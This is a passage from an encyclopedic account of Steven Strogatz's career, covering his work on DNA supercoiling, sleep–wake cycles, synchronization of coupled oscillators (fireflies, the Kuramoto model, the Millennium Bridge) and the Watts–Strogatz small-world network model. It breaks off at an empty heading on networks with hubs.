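# Steven Strogatz: His Career, His Research on Synchronization and Small-World Networks, and His Writing on Mathematics

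## Education, university posts and first research

Steven Strogatz (born 1959) is an American applied mathematician at Cornell University. He studies nonlinear systems, which do not respond in proportion to what acts on them, so their behaviour cannot be predicted by adding up the behaviour of their parts. As a researcher, he is known mostly for his work on how rhythms synchronize and for the "small-world" model of networks, which he published with his student Duncan Watts in 1998. He also writes about mathematics for the general public.

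### Princeton, Cambridge and the geometry of DNA

Strogatz first tried research at the Loomis Chaffee School in Connecticut, where a geometry teacher mentioned a problem he had never seen anyone solve. The problem was to prove that a triangle with two angle bisectors of equal length also has two equal sides. The result is awkward to prove, and Strogatz told Princeton Alumni Weekly that he needed about six months of steady thinking to find a proof.

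Strogatz almost gave up mathematics at Princeton. His first course there, linear algebra for students who had done well at school, began with the definition of a field and tested their aptitude for abstract proof. In *Who Cares About Fireflies?*, he calls the experience dreadful and concedes that rigorous proof "wasn't my natural strength". A course in complex variables under Elias Stein, much closer to the calculus he had enjoyed at school, brought him back. He liked mathematics applied to nature, which he thought was physics because he did not know that applied mathematics existed. In his third year he added the biology and chemistry that American medical schools require, but he dropped the idea of becoming a doctor when he saw that it would leave no room for quantum mechanics. The biology was still useful for his senior thesis, "The Mathematics of Supercoiled DNA: An Essay in Geometric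 Biology", which he wrote under the geometer Frederick Almgren. He graduated in 1980.

DNA supercoils when the double helix coils up on itself, as a telephone cord does. The mathematics is simplest when the molecule closes into a ring, as it does in most bacteria. The two strands of the ring wind around each other, and the linking number, Lk, counts how many times they do so. As long as neither strand breaks, no amount of bending or stretching can change the count. In a relaxed ring lying flat, the helix makes one turn about every 10.5 base pairs (the rungs of the ladder), so a ring of 5,250 base pairs has a linking number of 500. Once the ring leaves the plane, the count splits into two parts:

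Lk = Tw + Wr

The twist, Tw, is the number of turns the strands make about the molecule's central axis. The writhe, Wr, measures how the axis coils through space. *DNA supercoiling in bacteria*, a review of the physics, describes it as the average number of times the axis crosses itself over all viewing directions, with each crossing counted as positive or negative according to its handedness. Twist and writhe can convert into each other, but in an unbroken ring their sum stays fixed.

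In the 1970s this equation had led to a puzzle. Animal and plant cells wrap their DNA around protein spools. A spool with its DNA is called a nucleosome, and a string of nucleosomes forms chromatin. The DNA takes nearly two left-handed turns around each spool, so biologists expected each nucleosome to lower the linking number of a ring of DNA by almost 2. To test this, they let an enzyme cut and reseal the ring's strands until it relaxed, with and without nucleosomes, and compared the linking numbers. Segura, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Intracellular nucleosomes constrain a DNA linking number difference of −1.26*, describe the result for the ring-shaped DNA of the virus SV40, which had a linking number deficit of about 26 and carried 24 to 27 nucleosomes. Each nucleosome therefore seemed to lower the linking number by only about 1.

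Strogatz helped to propose an answer in March 1981, during his first year at Trinity College, Cambridge, where he was a Marshall Scholar until 1982. In *Structure of chromatin and the linking number of DNA*, Worcel, Strogatz and Riley (1981) considered the DNA between nucleosomes as well as the DNA wound around them. Recent observations had suggested that chromatin forms a zigzag ribbon, whose repeating unit is a pair of nucleosomes with a stretch of relaxed spacer DNA between them. Each nucleosome has −1¾ turns of DNA, so a count that ignores the spacer gives −3½ for the pair. But the spacers in a zigzag also cross, which changes the writhe. With one crossing in each unit, they calculated a total of −2 for the pair, or −1 per nucleosome, which matched the experiments. They also built space-filling models and showed that twisting the ribbon would produce a cylinder 250 ångströms (25 nanometres)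 across, like the chromatin fibre.

Later evidence has supported the zigzag better than the number. Zhurkin and Norouzi (2021), in *Topological polymorphism of nucleosome fibers and folding of chromatin*, report that the fibre models of the 1980s went untested for about twenty years, until crystallographers solved the structure of a block of four nucleosomes. Fibres of that kind had a value near −1.5. Newer methods, which map contacts between neighbouring nucleosomes across a whole genome, generally favour an irregular, changeable zigzag over the regular coil shown in textbooks. The value also seems to vary with the spacing between nucleosomes. When Zhurkin's group made DNA rings with nucleosomes at exact intervals, a spacing of 167 base pairs gave −1.4 per nucleosome and a spacing of 172 gave −0.9. The five-base-pair difference is half a turn of the helix, enough to make the next nucleosome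 face the other way.

Segura and colleagues inserted nearly 1,200 different nucleosomes into tiny rings of DNA in living yeast, one per ring, and found that a nucleosome lowers the linking number by 1.26 on average. The wrapping of the DNA around the spool and a slight overtwisting of the helix account for that figure without a contribution from the spacers. They attribute the older value of 1 partly to uncertain counts of nucleosomes and partly to imprecise readings of the gels that separate DNA by linking number. If they are right, Worcel, Strogatz and Riley were explaining a discrepancy that was partly an experimental error, although the spacing experiments support their idea that the DNA between the spools matters.

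### Chemical waves and the sleep–wake cycle

Strogatz's interest in rhythm owes much to Arthur Winfree, a theoretical biologist whose book *The Geometry of Biological Time* (1980) treated heartbeats, body clocks and certain chemical reactions as one mathematical subject. All are oscillators, which repeat a cycle, and Winfree tracked each by its phase, or how far it is through its current cycle, usually written as an angle. He and Strogatz worked together on chemical mixtures that oscillate. In a thin layer of such a mixture, waves of reaction form rotating spirals. In a deep layer, the spiral extends into a scroll, like a rolled-up sheet of paper that turns about a central thread. Strogatz's website lists their first paper on the subject as "Singular Filaments Organize Chemical Waves in Three Dimensions" (1983). The filament is the central thread, and it is singular because every phase of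 the cycle meets there, so the phase has no value on the thread itself. A filament can close into a ring, and the ring can twist, link with others or form a knot. Winfree and Strogatz could use the mathematics of twisting and linking that Strogatz had learned from studying DNA to work out which shapes were possible.

For his doctorate at Harvard, Strogatz turned to an oscillator in people, the cycle of sleep and waking. He wrote his thesis, *The Mathematical Structure of the Human Sleep-Wake Cycle* (1986), under Richard Kronauer and the sleep researcher Charles Czeisler. The thesis used data from volunteers who had lived for weeks in rooms without clocks, daylight or any other sign of the time, and who went to bed whenever they chose.

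Such people still have a daily rhythm of body temperature, with a period of a little over 24 hours. At first they sleep in step with it, but in some of them the sleep–wake cycle later lengthens while the temperature cycle changes little. If the temperature cycle takes 25 hours and the sleep–wake cycle takes 30, each bedtime falls five hours later in the temperature cycle than the last, and after five sleeps the two cycles line up as they did at the start. The simplest mathematical model is a pair of coupled oscillators, each influencing the other's timing. Strong coupling keeps them in step, but they drift if it is too weak for the difference in their natural speeds.

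The drift is valuable to researchers because bedtimes in isolation move through the whole temperature cycle. At home, people go to bed at about the same point in that cycle every night, after about the same number of hours awake, so researchers cannot tell which of the two is making them sleepy. In *Circadian pacemaker interferes with sleep onset at specific times each day*, Strogatz, Kronauer and Czeisler (1987) took the records of 15 people whose rhythms had separated in this way and plotted when they fell asleep against the phase of their body temperature. Sleep onsets clustered around two peaks, one at the lowest point of temperature and another, which earlier reports had missed, 9 to 10 hours later. The subjects rarely fell asleep in two zones between the peaks.

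The three assumed that these peaks and zones keep their places in the temperature cycle when a person lives an ordinary 24-hour day. Body temperature is usually lowest towards the end of the night. If the low comes at five in the morning, the peak 9 or 10 hours later falls at two or three in the afternoon, the time of the siesta. By the same reasoning, one of the zones falls about one to three hours before a person's usual bedtime, which would explain why going to bed early to catch up on sleep so often fails. They also suggested that a badly timed body clock might cause insomnia in people with disrupted schedules, but this was conjecture, since the subjects were normal sleepers.

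Experiments of a different design provide good support for the evening zone. *The forbidden zone for sleep is more robust in adolescents* (2024) credits its first description to Peretz Lavie, who in 1986 gave men seven-minute opportunities to sleep, each followed by thirteen minutes awake, for 36 hours. Whether Lavie asked them to sleep or to resist sleep, they slept less in the two to three hours before their usual bedtime, and much more readily once it arrived. The agreement is useful evidence because the people in isolation had chosen their own bedtimes, while Lavie imposed a timetable, so the two methods have different weaknesses. The 2024 study treated the zone as established and compared its strength in 44 adolescents and 44 adults, who lived for just over three days on a cycle of two hours of dim light and two of darkness. In naps that began during the two hours before melatonin, a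 night-time hormone, started to rise, the adolescents took 19 minutes on average to fall asleep and the adults took 9.

Sleep is also an example of nonlinearity. Strogatz, Kronauer and Czeisler argued in a 1986 paper in the journal *Sleep* that the body clock has more influence than time awake on how long people sleep, so the effect of a late night depends on the clock's phase when the person falls asleep. If sleep were proportional to time awake, the same number of extra hours awake would always add the same amount of sleep.

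Researchers disagreed about the underlying mechanism, and partly still do. Kronauer's model had two coupled oscillators, while the rival two-process model has one clock and a pressure to sleep that builds up during waking and drains away during sleep. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* notes that the models also differed on light. The two-process model had light act directly on the clock, and Kronauer objected to this in a commentary printed with the model's 1984 version. Anatomy supported direct action, since a nerve tract runs straight from the retina to the clock in the brain. In 1986 Kronauer, Strogatz and seven others published a paper in *Science*, listed on Strogatz's website, reporting that bright light resets the human clock independently of when a person sleeps.

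### MIT, Cornell and the textbook

From 1986 to 1989 Strogatz held a National Science Foundation fellowship at Harvard and at Boston University, where he worked with Nancy Kopell, a mathematician who studies rhythms in the nervous system. He was moving from pairs of oscillators to large groups of them, such as fireflies that flash in unison. Two oscillators have only one connection between them, but in a larger group it matters which oscillators influence which others. This pattern of influence is a network, a set of points, or nodes, joined in pairs by links.

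Strogatz taught in the mathematics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1989 to 1994. In 1991 he won its Baker award for undergraduate teaching. According to his website, this is MIT's only institute-wide teaching prize, and students alone choose the winners. In 1994 he moved to Cornell and published the textbook *Nonlinear Dynamics and Chaos*.

The book begins with systems that have a single changing quantity and draws them before it solves them. An early example is the equation

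ẋ = sin x

where ẋ stands for the speed at which x changes. Calculus gives an exact solution for a starting value x₀:

t = ln |(csc x₀ + cot x₀) / (csc x + cot x)|

This is correct, but almost no help in predicting what x will do. Strogatz instead has the reader sketch the curve of sin x, which requires no integration, and imagine a particle on the horizontal axis. The particle moves right where the curve is above the axis, moves left where it is below, and stands still where the two meet. A particle that starts at π/4 moves right, speeds up until π/2, then slows down and settles towards π. A small nudge away from π dies out, whereas a small nudge away from 0 grows.

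With two quantities the line becomes a plane, where a path can close on itself. The book represents a self-sustaining oscillator as a closed path that neighbouring paths approach. A third quantity makes chaos possible. The rules of a chaotic system involve no chance, yet tiny errors in measuring its starting state grow until prediction fails, a point Strogatz returned to in The Believer's *An Interview with Steven Strogatz*. Each stage includes examples from physics, biology, chemistry and engineering, and a reader needs only calculus, linear algebra and some physics. The third edition (2024) added a chapter on the Kuramoto model of synchronization. The treatment is not fully rigorous, as the book states some basic theorems without proving them.

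In a 2019 prize citation, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics called the textbook "important and influential". Prashanth Ramakrishna, who interviewed Strogatz for The Believer, recalls picking it up to supplement a course on chaos, when mathematics meant theorems and proofs to him. Soon afterwards, he says, he was modelling the sleep–wake cycles of adolescent rats and the reflection of pulse waves in arteries.

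Cornell gave Strogatz its Jacob Gould Schurman professorship in 2007. In 2016 it gave him the Weiss fellowship, its highest teaching prize, which goes to two or three faculty members a year. Since 2023 he has been the first holder of the Winokur chair for the public understanding of science and mathematics. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 2024, with applied physical sciences as his primary section and applied mathematics as his secondary section.

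## How oscillators fall into step

### Fireflies that nudge one another

In parts of southeast Asia, thousands of male fireflies gather in riverside trees at night and flash in unison. They have no leader, and each insect shifts its own rhythm in response to the flashes it sees. In *Synchronization of Pulse-Coupled Biological Oscillators* (1990), Mirollo and Strogatz proved that for idealized fireflies these adjustments are enough to bring a whole population into step.

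Strogatz and Renato Mirollo generalized a 1975 model of the heart's pacemaker cells by the mathematician Charles Peskin. Each oscillator builds up a charge, x, from 0 to 1. At 1 it fires, drops back to 0 and starts again. Whenever one oscillator fires, every other oscillator's charge jumps by a fixed amount, ε, or to 1 if that is nearer. Between jumps, the charge rises more and more slowly as it approaches 1, like the voltage on a leaky capacitor.

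The flattening brings oscillators together. Suppose A and B are identical and B runs slightly behind. A fires when B is near the top of its curve, where charge builds slowly, so the jump saves B a lot of time. Moments later B fires, but A has only just restarted and is on the steep part of the curve, where the same jump saves little time. B has gained more time than A, so the gap has narrowed. Once the gap is small enough, A's flash takes B to the threshold, and from then on they fire together. If the charge rose in a straight line, the two gains would be equal and the gap would never change.

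Mirollo and Strogatz solved the problem exactly for one family of curves:

x = (1/b) ln(1 + (e^b − 1)φ)

Here φ is the phase, measured as the fraction of the cycle completed, and a larger b means a stronger bend. If b = 3, ε = 0.1, and B is 70% of the way through its cycle just after A fires, then B is at 80% after A's next flash and at 97% after the one following. The flash after that carries B over the threshold. The gains balance and the gap stays the same at only one starting point, 58%. This point is unstable because each round of firing multiplies B's distance from it by e^(2bε), or about 1.8.

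The theorem extends this to any number of oscillators, if they are identical and each one nudges all the others. They synchronize from almost every starting state, meaning that a random start has zero probability of failing to synchronize. The proof treats a group of oscillators that fire together as a single, stronger oscillator. A full round of firing expands volumes in the space of possible phases. It also turns any state from which no two groups ever merge into another such state. If the set of these states had any volume, a round of firing would produce a larger volume that still fit inside the set, which is impossible, so the set has zero volume. From almost every start, then, two groups eventually merge, and the same argument applies to the remaining groups until only one is left. In a simulation of 100 oscillators with random starts, all were firing together by the ninth cycle.

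Peskin had also conjectured that oscillators would synchronize even if they were not quite identical, but the theorem does not settle this. The question matters for real insects, whose rhythms vary. The common American firefly, *Photinus pyralis*, does not usually synchronize, and Mirollo and Strogatz thought the most likely reason was its irregular rhythm. A male's cycle varies in length by about one part in 20, compared with one in 200 for a Thai species that does synchronize. Some fireflies also delay their next flash after seeing another, whereas the model only allows them to flash sooner.

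### The Kuramoto model

The physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto had already found a way to deal with unequal oscillators. In his model, introduced in 1975, they influence one another continuously instead of in sudden pulses:

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + (K/N) Σ_j sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Each of the N oscillators has a phase θ_i and a natural frequency ω_i, and K is the strength of the coupling. An oscillator speeds up in response to others slightly ahead of it and slows down in response to others slightly behind.

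To measure how well the population keeps together, picture each oscillator as a point moving round a circle of radius 1. The average position of the points lies at a distance r from the centre, in a direction ψ:

r e^(iψ) = (1/N) Σ_j e^(iθ_j)

The distance r is called the order parameter. It is 1 when all the phases agree and close to 0 when they are scattered. The model then takes a simpler form:

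dθ_i/dt = ω_i + K r sin(ψ − θ_i)

Each oscillator responds only to the population's average, whose pull strengthens as the population becomes more orderly. This feedback loop explains why synchrony sets in at a threshold.

Kuramoto found the threshold for an infinite population whose frequencies have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, g(ω), measured from the mean. Oscillators with frequencies within Kr of the mean lock to the average, while the rest drift past it. The drifting ones contribute nothing to r, because their effects cancel, so the locked ones must produce by themselves the value of r that keeps them locked. For r above zero this requires

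1 = K ∫ cos²θ g(Kr sin θ) dθ

with the integral running from −π/2 to π/2. As r shrinks to zero, the integral becomes πg(0)/2, which gives the critical coupling:

K_c = 2/(π g(0))

A narrow distribution has a high peak, so similar oscillators need only weak coupling. One distribution allows an exact answer for r as well. This is the Lorentzian, a bell-shaped curve with long tails, for which g(0) = 1/(πγ), where γ is the half-width at half the peak's height. If γ is 0.5, K_c is 1. Above the threshold,

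r = √(1 − K_c/K)

so at K = 2 the order parameter is about 0.71, and about 78% of the oscillators are locked. The change near the threshold is steep, since a coupling of only 1.1 already gives an r of 0.30.

This calculation identifies the possible steady states but does not show which one a population will settle into. In 1991 Strogatz and Mirollo analyzed the stability of the unsynchronized state by treating the infinite population as a fluid spread around the circle. They found that above K_c, a slight clumping of phases grows exponentially, at a rate of K/2 − γ in the Lorentzian case. Below K_c, the unsynchronized state is only neutrally stable, so a small disturbance of the fluid does not die out. Yet r can still fall to zero, as they showed with Paul Matthews in 1992, because oscillators with different frequencies spread the disturbance ever more finely around the circle until it no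 longer affects the average. Physicists already knew of a similar effect in plasmas, called Landau damping.

In 2002 Kuramoto and Dorjsuren Battogtokh reported that a ring of identical oscillators could divide into a synchronized region and an unsynchronized one, even though every oscillator followed the same rule. Each oscillator influenced nearby oscillators more strongly than distant ones and responded with a lag. In 2004 Daniel Abrams and Strogatz named such patterns "chimera states", after the mythical monster made of parts of different animals, and solved the equations exactly for one form of coupling.

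### The Millennium Bridge

Strogatz also applied this mathematics to people. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it swayed from side to side under the crowd, by as much as 7 centimetres on the central span. Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, modelled the bridge as a weight on a weakly damped spring, with each walker pushing it left and right in turn. The sway in turn alters each walker's rhythm:

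dΘ_i/dt = Ω_i + C A sin(Ψ − Θ_i + α)

Here Θ_i is the walker's phase in the left–right cycle and Ω_i is their natural walking frequency. The sway has amplitude A and phase Ψ, C measures how sensitive walkers are to it, and α is a fixed lag. The equation closely resembles Kuramoto's, except that the sway takes the place of the crowd's average. If a few people happen to fall into step, the bridge moves slightly, which draws in others. In a small crowd, damping absorbs the effect. Wobbling and synchrony begin together at a critical crowd size, which in the simplest case is

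N_c = (4ζ/π) × k / (G C P(Ω₀))

where ζ is the bridge's damping ratio, k its stiffness and G the greatest sideways force of one walker, about 30 newtons. P(Ω₀) measures how common it is for people to walk at the bridge's own frequency.

For the north span, where engineers later tested the bridge with a growing crowd, the critical number was about 160. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because C had never been measured and Strogatz and colleagues estimated it by fitting their formula to the critical number seen in the test. They then used this value of C to calculate a typical sway of about 20 millimetres. That matches the largest movement in the test, although the engineers had stopped the test for safety while the sway was still growing. The model also reproduced the engineers' finding that the crowd's force rose in proportion to the bridge's velocity. In their supplement,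 Strogatz and colleagues call the equation for walkers "much more tentative" than the one for the bridge, and propose checking it by putting people one at a time on a moving platform.

In this model, people out of step with the bridge do no net work on it, because their pushes with and against its motion cancel. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues argue in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021) that the pushes do not cancel. One of them, the Cambridge engineer Allan McRobie, also co-wrote the 2005 paper.

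Their argument starts with balance. Imagine two walkers who put down opposite feet at the same moment, as mirror images of each other. On a still bridge their sideways forces cancel. If the bridge moves left while their feet are down, one leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other slants more and pushes harder. The difference acts to the left, in the direction the bridge is already moving. Averaged over many steps, each walker therefore cancels a little of the bridge's damping. If the bridge has damping c₀ and the average walker adds a negative amount σ, the total reaches zero at

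N_crit = −c₀/σ

and with more people than this, any small sway grows.

Belykh and colleagues tested the formula on three computer models of walking, adding people one at a time, up to 275. One model fixed the timing of every step, so the walkers could not synchronize, but the bridge still began to wobble near the predicted number of people. In another, walkers synchronized easily, but only after the wobble had started. The team also reviewed reports of about 30 bridges that had swayed under crowds and found little sign that people had walked in step. The most definitive study estimated that 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways vibrations at once, neither at the average walking frequency. The well-known video of the Millennium Bridge's opening day shows heads and shoulders moving together, but it does not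 establish that people's footsteps were synchronized.

Engineers cured the wobble by adding dampers, but this does not settle the dispute, because both formulas make the critical crowd proportional to the damping and so predict that cure. The Clifton observations are better evidence, and they favour Belykh and colleagues. Their mechanism is also uncertain, however, because it depends on how people place their feet. In their simulations, walkers fed energy into the bridge if they balanced relative to fixed surroundings, but took energy out if they balanced relative to the moving deck. Laboratory experiments with virtual reality provide limited evidence that people balance relative to fixed surroundings. Synchrony may still strengthen a wobble once it has begun, in which case the 2005 model describes the wobble's growth better than its origin. Strogatz does not appear to have published a reply.

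### Which networks guarantee synchrony

In the 1990 theorem, every firefly sees every other. Mirollo and Strogatz also ran a few simulations of rings in which each oscillator nudged only its neighbours, and these always synchronized. They suspected that their oscillators would synchronize on any connected network, meaning one with a route between every pair of nodes.

Kuramoto's oscillators, by contrast, can fail to synchronize even when all have the same frequency. If twelve are linked in a ring, each 30 degrees ahead of the one before, every oscillator has one neighbour 30 degrees ahead and another 30 degrees behind, so the two pulls cancel. The pattern travels round the ring for ever and recovers from small disturbances. Removing one link turns the ring into a chain, which always synchronizes, as does any other tree (a connected network without loops). Adding links can therefore make synchrony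 less certain.

A network has global synchronization if identical Kuramoto oscillators on it end in step from almost every starting state. The possible states form a landscape whose height is the sum of 1 − cos(θ_i − θ_j) over all the links. The oscillators always move downhill. Full synchrony is the lowest point, but the oscillators may get stuck in another valley, such as the travelling pattern on the ring. Simulations cannot rule this out, because millions of random starts might all miss a small valley.

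Strogatz and two Cornell colleagues, Alex Townsend and Martin Kassabov, first asked how many links guarantee that a network will synchronize, however it is wired. Earlier proofs had lowered the share of other oscillators that each one must be linked to from 93.95% to 78.89%. In 2020 Townsend, Mike Stillman and Strogatz studied networks with connectivity approaching 75%, in which a travelling pattern is exactly on the border between stable and unstable. Kassabov, Strogatz and Townsend (2021), in *Sufficiently dense Kuramoto networks are globally synchronizing*, then proved that any network synchronizes if every oscillator is linked to more than 75% of the others. They had suspected that a lower figure would need a different kind of analysis, because the usual test of stability is inconclusive for the borderline networks. Lepsveridze and Zhang have since lowered the bound to slightly below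 75%. Some networks with a connectivity of about 68% do not synchronize, so the exact threshold lies between these two figures.

Far fewer links are enough if they are placed at random. In a random graph, each possible link is present with the same probability, p. With n nodes, the network is very likely to be connected once p exceeds (log n)/n by any fixed percentage. For a million nodes, that is an average of about 14 links each. Kassabov, Strogatz and Townsend (2022), in *A global synchronization theorem for oscillators on a random graph*, proved that synchrony is almost certain if p is much larger than (log n)²/n. For a million oscillators, they estimated that the probability of synchrony is above 99.9996% when p is above 0.01117. That threshold still means an average of about 11,000 links per oscillator, far more than the network needs to be connected.

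In *Expander Graphs Are Globally Synchronizing* (2022), Abdalla, Bandeira, Kassabov, Strogatz, Townsend and colleagues lowered the requirement for synchronization in large random graphs to the connectivity threshold. They worked with expanders, networks in which any two large groups of nodes have about as many links between them as chance would predict. A stable pattern with phases spread around the circle needs extra links between oscillators with similar phases, which a good expander lacks. If the phases all fit within half the circle, the oscillators pull together and synchronize.

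States between these two cases needed a longer argument. The proof takes the half of the circle with the fewest oscillators and widens it in small steps. If that half contains any oscillators, the links make the number inside grow so fast that the widened arc soon holds most of the population. This contradicts the choice of the half with the fewest oscillators, so that half must be empty.

Abdalla and colleagues went further and conjectured that, with probability approaching 1 as the number of nodes increases, a random network that grows one link at a time has global synchronization from the moment it becomes connected, and keeps it after every further link. Jain, Mizgerd and Sawhney (2025) proved this in *The Random Graph Process Is Globally Synchronizing*. When the network first becomes connected, some nodes still have only one link, so the expander theorem does not apply. Jain, Mizgerd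 and Sawhney showed that these poorly connected nodes are too far apart to sustain a separate pattern, and the rest of the network brings them into sync.

Random 3-regular graphs, in which every node has exactly three links, are also very likely to be connected, and mathematicians conjectured that they would synchronize. In *Random 3-regular graphs are not globally synchronizing*, Carvallo, Groisman and Mitsche disproved this second conjecture in October 2026 by proving that the probability of global synchronization tends to zero as the graph grows.

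Carvallo and colleagues found the cause in small loops. A large random 3-regular graph almost certainly contains a loop whose length is a multiple of four and whose surroundings branch like trees. Each node on the loop has two links along it and one leading out. They gave the loop a pattern of phases in which one neighbour on the loop has the same phase as the node and exerts no pull. The other neighbour differs by between 80 and 90 degrees, and its pull exactly balances that of the outside link. Further out, two outward links balance each inward one, so the phase differences shrink quickly, to about 30, 14 and 7 degrees. They are close to zero at the edge of the branching region, and a small correction makes the whole pattern a true equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable because every difference stays below 90 degrees.

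The 2025 and 2026 theorems are consistent because the number of links per node grows with the size of the network in one kind of network and stays fixed in the other. When a random graph of n nodes gains enough links to become connected, its nodes have about log n links on average. A small loop therefore has many links to the rest of the graph, and the graph's few poorly connected nodes are too scattered to form a loop themselves. In a 3-regular graph, each node on a loop has only one link leading out, however large the network is. Abdalla and colleagues proved global synchronization for random regular graphs with at least 600 links per node, and McRae later reduced the number to 35. None of these theorems covers random regular graphs with 4 to 34 links per node.

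## The small-world network model

### Crickets and handshakes

In the summer of 1995 Duncan Watts, an Australian doctoral student working with Strogatz at Cornell, was studying snowy tree crickets, which chirp in unison. He spent hours in a soundproof room waiting for a nervous cricket to chirp so that he could measure its timing. On the phone from Australia, his father mentioned the claim that everyone is within six handshakes of the President of the United States. Watts wondered whether it was true, and whether a tree full of crickets might be connected in the same way.

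Strogatz knew the idea from the film *Six Degrees of Separation* and found it tantalizing, but neither man was an expert on networks. In *Six Degrees*, an episode of the podcast Undiscovered about the work, he recalls that the project "verged on crackpot". They agreed to tell nobody, and to go back to the crickets if they got stuck.

Social scientists had already worked on the question. Ithiel de Sola Pool of MIT and Manfred Kochen of IBM treated acquaintances as a branching tree and calculated that two intermediaries would link a typical pair of people in a population of 200 million. In reality the branches overlap, because friends tend to share friends. Kleinfeld (2002) writes in *Could It Be a Big World After All?* that Pool and Kochen circulated their papers privately for two decades because they never felt they had "broken the back of the problem".

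Their work prompted the psychologist Stanley Milgram to try an experiment. Travers and Milgram asked 296 volunteers in Nebraska and Boston to get a folder to a stockbroker who lived in Sharon, Massachusetts (*An Experimental Study of the Small World Problem*, 1969). Each person could send it only to someone they knew on first-name terms. The volunteers sent on 217 folders, and 64 reached the stockbroker, through an average of 5.2 intermediaries.

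This is weak evidence for six degrees of separation. Most of the folders never arrived, and a long chain has more chances to break than a short one, so the completed chains probably understate the usual distance. Kleinfeld also points out that 100 of the volunteers owned blue-chip shares, which gave them an advantage in reaching a stockbroker. She found an earlier study in Milgram's papers at Yale. Only 3 of its 60 folders reached their target, and Milgram never published the results. Watts later repeated the experiment by e-mail, with 24,163 participants and 18 targets. Columbia Magazine reports that only 384 chains were completed, and that his team's estimate of five to seven steps accounts for the broken ones.

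In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that if A is close to both B and C, then B and C probably know each other too. A close friendship is therefore rarely a bridge, meaning the only route between two groups, because a mutual friend usually provides another. Ties between casual acquaintances are more likely to be bridges, so removing one should on average disrupt the paths through a network more than removing a close friendship. Granovetter made his argument mostly in words and did not show how many bridges a network needs before short paths connect everyone.

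### Rewiring a ring

Watts and Strogatz began with two imaginary worlds of six billion people, each of whom knows 100 others. In the first, everyone stands in a ring and knows the 50 people on either side, so a message to the far side takes 60 million steps. In the second, everyone's acquaintances are chosen at random from the whole world. Five steps are enough to reach anyone, because 100 to the fifth power is ten billion. However, hardly anyone's friends know each other. Real societies have groups of friends who know each other and, if Milgram was right, short chains as well.

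Watts and Strogatz (1998), in *Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks*, built a model that starts with a ring of n nodes, each linked to its k nearest neighbours, half of them on each side. A computer then goes round the ring clockwise and considers each node's link to the next node. With probability p, it moves the far end of the link to a node chosen at random, avoiding duplicate links. On the next lap it does the same for links to the second-nearest neighbours, and so on until it has considered every link once. The number of links stays the same. If p is 0 the ring is unchanged, and if p is 1 the result is essentially a random graph.

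Two quantities describe the result. The path length, L, is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. The clustering coefficient, C, measures how far a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. For a node v with k_v neighbours,

C_v = (links among the neighbours of v) / (k_v(k_v − 1)/2)

and C is the average of C_v over all nodes. In a network of friends, it is the fraction of a person's pairs of friends who are friends with each other.

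With n = 1,000 and k = 10, one step on the ring covers at most five places, so the farthest node is 100 steps away and the average distance is about half that, in agreement with the general formula L ≈ n/2k = 50. Each node's ten neighbours form 45 pairs, of which 30 are linked, so C is 0.67. In the random graph, a node reaches about 10 others in one step, 100 in two and 1,000 in three, which gives L ≈ ln n/ln k = 3. Two neighbours of the same node are no more likely to be linked than any other pair, so C is about k/n, or 0.01.

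As p increases, L falls much sooner than C. A single shortcut between opposite points of the ring reduces L by about a quarter, because it also shortens paths between the neighbours of its two ends, their neighbours, and so on. Moving that one link lowers C by less than 0.1%, since it breaks up only the few triangles that contained it. A triangle survives if all three of its links stay in place, which has probability (1 − p)³. When p is 0.01, about 50 of the 5,000 links have moved and C has fallen by only 3%, but L has fallen by about four-fifths. Watts and Strogatz called networks in this range, with high clustering and short paths, small-world networks.

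The range begins at a very low p, about 1/n according to a theorem in *Hamming Graph Metrics* (2025). Well below this threshold, a typical ring has no shortcuts and distances grow in proportion to n, while well above it distances grow only as the logarithm of n. At p = 1/n the expected number of shortcuts is k/2, which is five in the example above and would still be five in a ring of a million nodes.

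### Actors, power lines and a worm

The model shows that small-world networks can exist, but not that they are common. To find out whether they are, Watts and Strogatz needed complete maps of real networks, which were scarce in the 1990s. They found a map of the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* on a floppy disk in the Cornell library. They also used the high-voltage grid of the western United States and a database of film actors, in which two actors are linked if they have appeared in a film together. For each network they compared L and C with the values for a random graph of the same size and the same average number of links.

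| Network | Nodes | Links per node | L | L if random | C | C if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film actors | 225,226 | 61 | 3.65 | 2.99 | 0.79 | 0.00027 |
| Power grid | 4,941 | 2.67 | 18.7 | 12.4 | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| *C. elegans* | 282 | 14 | 2.65 | 2.25 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The actor network fits the description best, although linking everyone in a film's cast guarantees a lot of clustering. The power grid fits less well. Its paths are about 50% longer than those of a random graph, and it doesn't meet the model's assumption that k is much larger than ln n, which is 8.5 for the grid. Watts and Strogatz acknowledged that treating all nodes as identical and all links as equally strong and two-way was a crude approximation. They suggested from these cases that the small-world pattern was probably typical of large, sparse networks in nature. Three networks were too few to establish this,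 although Watts and Strogatz had chosen them for their interest and the availability of data, without knowing what the results would be.

They also simulated how shortcuts affect the spread of a disease, starting with one infected person. Each infected person stays ill for one unit of time, infects each healthy neighbour with probability r during that time, and then becomes immune or dies. The first few shortcuts sharply lowered the value of r at which the disease reached half the population. When the disease was infectious enough to reach everyone with or without shortcuts, the time it took to do so fell in much the same way as L.

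The practical worry is that people cannot tell from their own contacts when a few new links elsewhere have shortened the paths between people, which speeds up an epidemic. They do know if they have taken on more sexual partners, which also speeds it up. Shortcuts also made cooperation less likely in a simulated game, and let oscillators synchronize almost as readily as if each were linked to all the others.

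Facebook's data scientists later found that its users were about five links apart on average. This is much stronger evidence for short chains than Milgram's folders provided, at least among Facebook users. It does not address Kleinfeld's other objection, that race and income can prevent people from using those chains. In one study she reviewed, 33% of the folders that white volunteers in Los Angeles sent toward white targets in New York arrived, compared with only 13% of those meant for black targets.

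### Networks with hubs

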